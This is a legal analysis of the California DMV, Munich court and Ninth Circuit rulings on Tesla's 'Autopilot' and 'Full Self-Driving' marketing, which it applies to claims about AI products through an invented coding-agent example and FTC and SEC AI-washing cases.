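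The DMV gave Tesla 60 days to change its marketing, though some reports give the figure as 90. The DMV used the figure of 60 in both December and February, and it matches the deadline of 14 February in Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading ‘Autopilot’ marketing*, which is 60 days after 16 December. Transport Topics describes the 90 days as time "to appeal or come into compliance", so the longer figure probably includes a period for appeals.

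Tesla first said that sales in California would "continue uninterrupted", which O'Kane took as a sign that the company would not comply. In January 2026, however, it stopped offering Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada. On 17 February the DMV confirmed that Tesla had stopped using the word in its Californian marketing and would keep its licences. Electrek notes that the deadline coincided with Tesla's switch from selling FSD for a single payment of $8,000 to a subscription of $99 a month, and that the end of Autopilot pushed owners towards the subscription. The order may therefore have cost Tesla little. Electrek wrongly calls the outcome a settlement. The DMV imposed the terms, and Tesla was already challenging them in court.

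The DMV required no further change to the name "Full Self-Driving Capability", since Tesla had already replaced "Capability" with "(Supervised)". Cox's finding was about the old name, and the DMV's acceptance of the new one is an enforcement choice, not a ruling that it is lawful. That acceptance is also difficult to reconcile with the 2022 accusation, in which the DMV argued that a notice contradicting a label cannot cure it. By that reasoning, a contradictory word in brackets should not cure it either. The likely difference is that a buyer can miss a notice at the foot of a page, but anyone who reads the new name also reads "Supervised". Even so, Cox thought it would be no great burden for Tesla to change its marketing further and make clear that its cars do not drive themselves.

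### Tesla's petition

On 13 February 2026, a day before the deadline, Tesla petitioned the Los Angeles County Superior Court to set aside the DMV's order (case number 26STCP00629). Tesla called the order "deeply flawed" and said it "wrongfully and baselessly" labels the company a false advertiser (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*). Tesla made much the same arguments as at the hearing: that it repeatedly told buyers they had to supervise the car, that the DMV never proved anyone was misled, and that the order is unconstitutional.

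*Tesla’s battle with the California Department of Motor Vehicles isn’t over* (Korosec, 2026) says the suit reopened a dispute that had seemed settled only days before. Tesla had already avoided the suspension, so it is mainly seeking to have the finding removed. That could help it considerably against customers who are suing over the same promises, although a federal appeals court has since decertified the buyers' class action, as Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports. No ruling on the petition had emerged by early December 2026, so the DMV's decision stands, but citations of it should note that Tesla is challenging it.

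### What SB 1398 requires

California's legislature passed SB 1398 early in the DMV's case. According to Agraz, legislative records show lawmakers thought names such as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" were confusing drivers and making roads less safe. The law applies to any "partial driving automation feature", which it defines as SAE Level 2.

As enacted, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1398* (2022) requires anyone who sells a new passenger car with a Level 2 feature, or adds such a feature through a software update, to give the buyer or owner a separate notice that names the feature and clearly describes its functions and limits. The manufacturer must supply dealers with suggested wording, and a dealer who reasonably relies on it is not liable if it proves inadequate. Breaking the notice rule is an infraction, a minor offence.

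It also bars manufacturers and dealers from naming or describing a Level 2 feature in language that "implies or would otherwise lead a reasonable person to believe" that the car can function as an autonomous vehicle or that the feature has "functionality not actually included". The second restriction would cover a manufacturer that advertises its Level 2 system as stopping at traffic lights when it does not, even if every buyer knew that the driver had to watch the road.

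A company that breaches the naming rule risks its licence, because the breach counts as a misleading advertisement under § 11713, the provision under which the DMV had already charged Tesla. Nothing in the text allows the notice to excuse a misleading name. The notice would also be a weak defence, because the seller only has to provide it when delivering the car or the update. For the same reason, the Munich regional court disregarded the warnings that Tesla's buyers received at handover.

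SB 1398 names no company or product, contrary to common reports that it banned "Full Self-Driving" by name. The DMV must show what a reasonable person would believe about each name. Tesla kept selling "Full Self-Driving Capability" for about a year after the law took effect, and it still uses "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in California.

The DMV added the new law, § 24011.5, to its amended accusation against Tesla and relied on it again in its July 2025 brief. Most of the advertisements in the case date from 2021 and 2022, before the law existed, but Tesla kept using both names in 2023 and later. It is unclear how much the final decision relies on § 24011.5, because the DMV announced only that Tesla had violated "state law", without listing the provisions. This appears to be the only case in which anyone has tried to enforce the naming rule.

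### A naming rule compared with a general ban

The DMV brought its original charges without SB 1398, and its arguments about the names have barely changed since, which suggests that the general ban on misleading advertising was already enough. That ban, Section 11713, applies to any untrue or misleading statement in a car advertisement, including unintentional ones, according to the DMV. SB 1398 is much narrower. It covers only Level 2 features, so it would not apply to a company that exaggerated what a Level 4 robotaxi can do. It is also hard to apply to promises about the future, because a company that says a function will arrive next year has not claimed that the feature already includes it.

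The naming rule makes a case easier to prove. In 2022 the DMV had to argue that "Autopilot" was a claim about the car and not simply a brand. That argument is no longer necessary, because § 24011.5 applies the same test to names as to any other marketing language. The section also specifies what a name must not suggest, using a legal definition of autonomy and a particular edition of the SAE standard. Before launching a product, a company can check a proposed name against those much more easily than against the single word "misleading".

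A rule about particular language is more open to a free-speech challenge, though, than a ban on misleading statements, which is fairly safe because the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. Tesla argued that § 24011.5 is invalid on its face because it also covers names that mislead nobody, an argument it made against no other provision. The "reasonable person" test is a good answer to that argument, but no appellate court is known to have ruled on it.

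The DMV's abandoned 2016 draft combined a list of suspect words with a test of what a "reasonably prudent person" would believe. SB 1398 kept a similar test but left out the list. With the list, the DMV could have challenged "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" almost as soon as Tesla had both on sale, and it would have had much less to prove. Instead, it needed more than four years and a five-day hearing to establish what the two names meant. But companies can invent names faster than officials can list them, and a fixed list would also catch harmless uses of the listed words. California's choice therefore seems right for a market in which names keep changing.

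## How to apply the Tesla cases to claims about other AI products

No court has to follow any of the Tesla rulings when it judges claims about a chatbot or a coding tool. For most AI products, the rulings are at best persuasive authority, which courts may follow if they find the reasoning good, rather than binding precedent, which they must follow. Some of the rulings are much more persuasive than others. A statute such as SB 1398 binds everyone within its scope, but outside that scope it is only a policy example for other lawmakers to copy.

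### How much weight each one can bear

German judges generally need not follow other courts' rulings, even those of higher courts. But a regional court in Munich has good reason to follow the OLG, which hears its appeals. The 2021 appeal judgment is therefore the strongest German authority on Tesla's names, and it favours sellers. The public knows its reasoning only from press reports, so anyone relying on it in court would need the judgment itself.

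The 2020 ruling has no authority on the points the OLG reversed, including both names. Its criticism of vague notices is still worth using as an argument if the citation mentions the reversal.

Under section 11425.60 of California's Government Code, nobody may expressly rely on an agency decision as precedent unless the agency has designated it as one. The California DMV mentioned no designation when it announced the Tesla decision or when it confirmed Tesla's compliance in February 2026. Agencies must keep an index of designated decisions, so a lawyer can check. Even without a designation, the decision shows how one regulator interprets product names, and a court elsewhere may find the reasoning useful.

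| | Who is bound | Use for other AI products |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Munich regional court, 2020 | Nobody, on the points reversed | A source of arguments about unclear notices |
| Munich appeal court, 2021 | Tesla and the Wettbewerbszentrale | Persuasive, on names in context and on dated promises |
| DMV decision, 2025 | Tesla, unless its court challenge succeeds | Persuasive, on names that a notice contradicts |
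| SB 1398 | Car makers and dealers, for Level 2 features | Policy example |

People still cite the overturned Munich ruling partly because the most detailed commentary on it predates the appeal. The commentaries by Ayad and Schuster and by Spirit Legal, and the Reuters report in Business Insider, all date from 2020. An author who learns of the case from these texts will describe a ban that no longer exists. Liza Dixon's *Autonowashing* (2020), an early academic article on exaggerated claims about driving automation, discusses Tesla's marketing but predates even the first ruling.

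### Six steps and an invented example

The courts and the DMV disagreed about Tesla, but they asked similar questions in a similar order, and those questions work for other products. Suppose a company sells Corvid, a coding agent that takes a written task and changes the customer's software by itself. On its order page in March 2026, the company calls Corvid "your autonomous engineer". Below that, it promises "working code from a one-line request" and says that by the end of the year Corvid will release the code to the customer's own users. A footer in small grey type reads: "A qualified person must review all output before use."

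Assessing a claim requires a record of **its exact words and date**, including a copy of the whole page with its footer and a note of which version of the product was on sale. The Munich order and the DMV's accusation were both tied to particular wordings. A finding about "autonomous engineer" would not automatically cover a later name, just as Cox's finding about "Full Self-Driving Capability" did not cover "(Supervised)". The Corvid page makes several claims, and each needs its own answer.

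**Audience.** Corvid's page addresses managers of software teams, but anyone with a credit card can order, including a shop owner who employs no programmers. The manager has staff who can review code, but a product that needs expert review may be close to worthless to the shop owner. German law protects business buyers as well as consumers against misleading advertising. A seller who uses one page to sell to both groups should expect a court to ask what the shop owner would understand.

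**Stating what the words suggest** requires a sentence that could turn out to be false. "Autonomous engineer" could mean that Corvid works through a task without instructions at every step, or that nobody needs to check the result. The seller will defend the first meaning and a critic will allege the second, and a dictionary can't show which one buyers have in mind. The best evidence is a survey that shows the full page to prospective buyers who have never used Corvid, then asks what they would do with the code Corvid returns. Surveying only Corvid's subscribers would repeat the mistake Tesla made when it surveyed its own drivers.

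**The test should measure what the product did on the date of the claim.** Suppose a tester gives the March version of Corvid 100 typical tasks. It gets 80 right and 20 wrong, and it warns the user about only 5 of the 20. A customer who checks only the flagged results will put 15 faulty changes into use, so somebody has to review all 100. As with Level 2 cars, the need for human supervision matters more than a high success rate. If Corvid had flagged all 20 failures, customers could safely have used the other 80 results without review, and "autonomous" would be a much fairer word at the same success rate. A better version released in September would not change the result for March.

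**Where the buyer sees the disclaimer matters.** Corvid's footer is clearer than Tesla's notice in the Munich case because it covers all output and says plainly what the customer must do. But no asterisk in the headline points to it, and it directly contradicts the headline. Warnings in the manual or at first login come too late to affect the purchase. Sellers usually answer that nobody could have missed the warnings. heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling* reports that Tesla makes this argument in its challenge to the DMV's decision, saying that customers cannot buy or use the features without encountering the warnings.

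American judges have sometimes read a claim together with its warning, as the Munich appeal court did. In December 2025 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, rejected a suit by Tesla investors over what Musk said about the technology's safety. The judges noted that Tesla had called for a "fully attentive driver", according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla, Elon Musk End Investor Autopilot Accusations on Appeal* (2025). They took Musk to mean that a driver with the technology is safer than a driver without it, not that the technology drives more safely than people do. The ruling is an unpublished memorandum and not binding precedent. Investors who allege fraud also have more to prove than an agency that wants to stop an advertisement. Still, anyone who cites the DMV decision against a disclaimer can expect the other side to cite this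 ruling.

**The remedy** should fit the harm. If the problem is the name, the natural remedy is an order to change it, which the DMV in effect obtained. If customers paid for an ability that Corvid lacked, they need refunds, which a new name wouldn't provide. If faulty code caused damage, advertising law is mostly the wrong tool. Under SB 1398, a car maker that complies with the law can still be liable for negligence or a defective product (AGORA, *California (2021-2022) SB 1398*). The $243 million judgment against Tesla over a fatal crash, which heise mentions, came from such a liability suit.

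The DMV has no power over coding agents, but its reasoning can be applied to Corvid alongside that of the two Munich courts.

| | Regional court's approach | Appeal court's approach (from press reports) | DMV's approach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Autonomous engineer" | Misleading, unless the footer corrects it | Probably allowed for software managers | Misleading |
| The footer | Clear enough, but the buyer must be led to it | Part of the context that readers understand | Cannot rescue the name |
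| "By the end of the year" | Misleading without good grounds | Misleading without good grounds | Covered by the general ban, hardly by SB 1398 |

The outcome under the appeal court's approach is the hardest to predict. The court reportedly relied on what visitors to Tesla's website already knew about the cars' limits. A software manager in 2026 has probably seen coding agents finish real tasks without help, and so has less reason than a German car buyer in 2019 to discount the word "autonomous". What buyers already know could therefore count against Corvid's seller, even though it protected Tesla. The seller's safest course is to state the limit in the headline, for instance "writes the code, your team approves it".

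### What American regulators have relied on

The two main American regulators of AI claims have so far had an easier task than the DMV, because they have mostly challenged statements they could check against a test or a company's records. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it, so it can win by showing that a company never did the testing, without proving what the product can do.

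The Workado case is the clearest example of a claim about measured performance. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the FTC alleged that independent testing had found it only 53% accurate on general text, barely better than chance. The FTC attributed this to the underlying model's training, which made it effective at classifying academic writing but not the ordinary web content that Workado also sold it for. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless the seller says what kind of material it applies to. The FTC finalized an order in August 2025 that requires Workado to have reliable evidence for any claim about how well its detectors work.

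IntelliVision said that its facial-recognition software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and no gender or racial bias. The FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for either claim, and pointed to government tests in which the company's algorithms did not rank in the top hundred. IntelliVision also said it had trained the software on millions of faces, but it had used the faces of about 100,000 people. The FTC's order became final in January 2025.

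DoNotPay is the closest match to Tesla. It called its subscription service "the world's first robot lawyer", a phrase that, like "Autopilot", compares a program with a skilled human. The FTC focused more on evidence than on what the phrase means. It alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer and had employed no lawyers to check the quality of its legal work. An order made final in February 2025 required the company to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers, and bars it from claiming without evidence that its service performs like a professional. For Corvid, the same approach would mean asking the seller for the tests that compared it with an engineer, which is simpler than arguing about the word "autonomous".

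The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled with two investment advisers in March 2024. Delphia had told clients that it used their data to make its AI better at picking investments, but the SEC found that Delphia did not have the abilities it claimed. The case depended on what Delphia had built, so the SEC did not need to test the AI's accuracy or interpret a product's name. Global Predictions called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and advertised "expert AI-driven forecasts". Its case is closer to a dispute over a label, but the SEC treated the label as a statement of fact and found it false. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, and neither admitted nor denied the findings.

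| Company | What the case rested on | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Workado | Measured accuracy | Final FTC order, August 2025 |
| IntelliVision | Test rankings, training data and missing evidence | Final FTC order, January 2025 |
| DoNotPay | A name with no testing behind it | Final FTC order, February 2025 |
| Delphia | Whether the advertised AI existed | SEC settlement, March 2024 |
| Global Predictions | A label and a description, read as facts | SEC settlement, March 2024 |
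| Rytr | What users could do with the tool | FTC order, set aside December 2025 |

Rytr appears on many lists of AI-washing cases but doesn't belong there, because nobody accused the company of exaggerating what its tool could do. Rytr sold a writing assistant that could produce customer reviews, and the FTC objected that users could flood the web with fake ones. In December 2025, after the Trump administration's AI Action Plan had called for a review of past orders, the FTC reopened the case and set the order aside. It concluded that the complaint had not shown a violation of the law and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. The reversal shows how quickly an agency's priorities can change, but it is little evidence of the FTC's view on false claims about what a product can do, since the same leadership had finalised the Workado order four months earlier.

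All these cases ended in settlements, so no judge tested the regulators' evidence or their reading of the law. In that respect the DMV decision is more useful than any of them, because Tesla fought the case through a five-day hearing and an independent judge gave reasons.

### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

The Tesla cases depended heavily on an agreed scale, the SAE levels. Courts have no comparable standard for deciding when a coding agent is "autonomous" or when a chatbot "reasons". The critic has to define the word first, and the seller can always propose a definition that is easier to meet.

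In *Rusoff v. The Happy Group*, decided in August 2026, shoppers argued that the words "pasture raised" on egg cartons did not meet industry standards. Kilpatrick's *Ninth Circuit reverses class certification in deceptive advertising litigation* explains that the courts excluded their expert on those standards, and without that expert the shoppers could not show that the case was suitable for a class action. Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit* states the general rule that buyers who measure a claim against an industry standard need proof of deception that works for the whole class. If an industry standard is hard to establish for eggs, it will be harder for AI agents, which are much newer. A survey of buyers avoids this problem because it shows what the word means to them, whether or not the industry has agreed on a standard.

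Most companies that sell AI products also do not need a license or approval from a regulator, so no agency has the leverage over them that the DMV and Europe's regulators had over Tesla. They risk a lawsuit or an FTC order, but these usually come long after the advertisement has influenced buyers. Medical devices are an exception because they need clearance before sale, so the Tesla cases are a closer guide to claims about them.

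AI products also change faster than cars. Cars from 2019 are still on the road, and engineers can still examine their computers, which is how Tesla's old hardware statement became a problem for the company again in 2026. A company can replace an AI model on its own servers overnight and permanently withdraw the old one, so a critic who waits a year may have nothing left to test. Anyone who suspects a claim is false should test it immediately and keep the inputs, the outputs and the version number. Fast progress also tempts sellers to describe next quarter's product in the present tense, as Cox complained Tesla did in its sentence on short and long trips.

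Other AI products are also usually less dangerous than cars. The Munich regional court argued that a risk to life calls for an especially clear notice. That argument applies to an AI product that gives medical advice, but only weakly to a program that writes slogans.

### Why buyers find it hard to sue together

Where no agency acts, buyers have to sue for themselves, and the Ninth Circuit made that harder on 16 October 2026 in *Losavio v. Tesla*. The plaintiffs are Californians who paid for FSD and say Tesla misled them about their cars' hardware. In August 2025 the trial judge, Rita Lin, had allowed a limited class action over Tesla's old statement that its cars had the hardware for full self-driving. Tesla does not pay for traditional advertising. It reaches buyers directly through its website, supported by its social media, its events and Musk's Twitter account, according to the order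 quoted in *Class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case* (2025). Lin concluded that thousands of buyers had probably been exposed to the claim.

The three appeal judges disagreed because the case raised too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen before paying, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Rule 23(b)(3) of the federal rules of procedure requires the questions that class members share to outweigh the individual ones. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Losavio v. Tesla Inc* (2026) explains that the buyers failed this test because they had not established that the whole class was exposed to the statement. The judges did not decide whether the statement was false, and the lawsuit continues without the class.

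The Chamber, a business lobby, argued in a brief supporting Tesla that a class may not include substantial numbers of people who never encountered the misleading statement. That is a fair point, since an advertisement can't have deceived someone who didn't see it. But the buyers' lawyers answer that the judges did not fully appreciate how important the hardware statement was to Tesla's marketing. Tesla's position is also a little awkward, because it argues against the DMV that no customer could miss its warnings, yet it persuaded the Ninth Circuit that buyers may well have missed one of its best-known promises. Both can be true if the warnings were on the order page and the promise was elsewhere, so a court should ask where each appeared.

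Together with the egg case, the ruling makes it difficult for buyers of AI products to bring a class action. Every customer sees a product's name, so exposure is easy to prove, but a name like "autonomous engineer" has no settled meaning. Many customers may never have read a more precise statement. The best candidate for a class action is therefore a specific claim on the page where everyone has to order, such as an accuracy figure next to the payment button.

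A single buyer can still sue, and someone who paid $8,000 for FSD might think it worthwhile, but hardly anyone would sue over a $20 monthly subscription. Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the Tesla buyers have asked the full Ninth Circuit to clarify the standard for class actions over deceptive advertising. Unless the court agrees with them, agencies and associations like the Wettbewerbszentrale will remain better placed than customers to challenge exaggerated AI claims, because they don't have to prove who read an advertisement.
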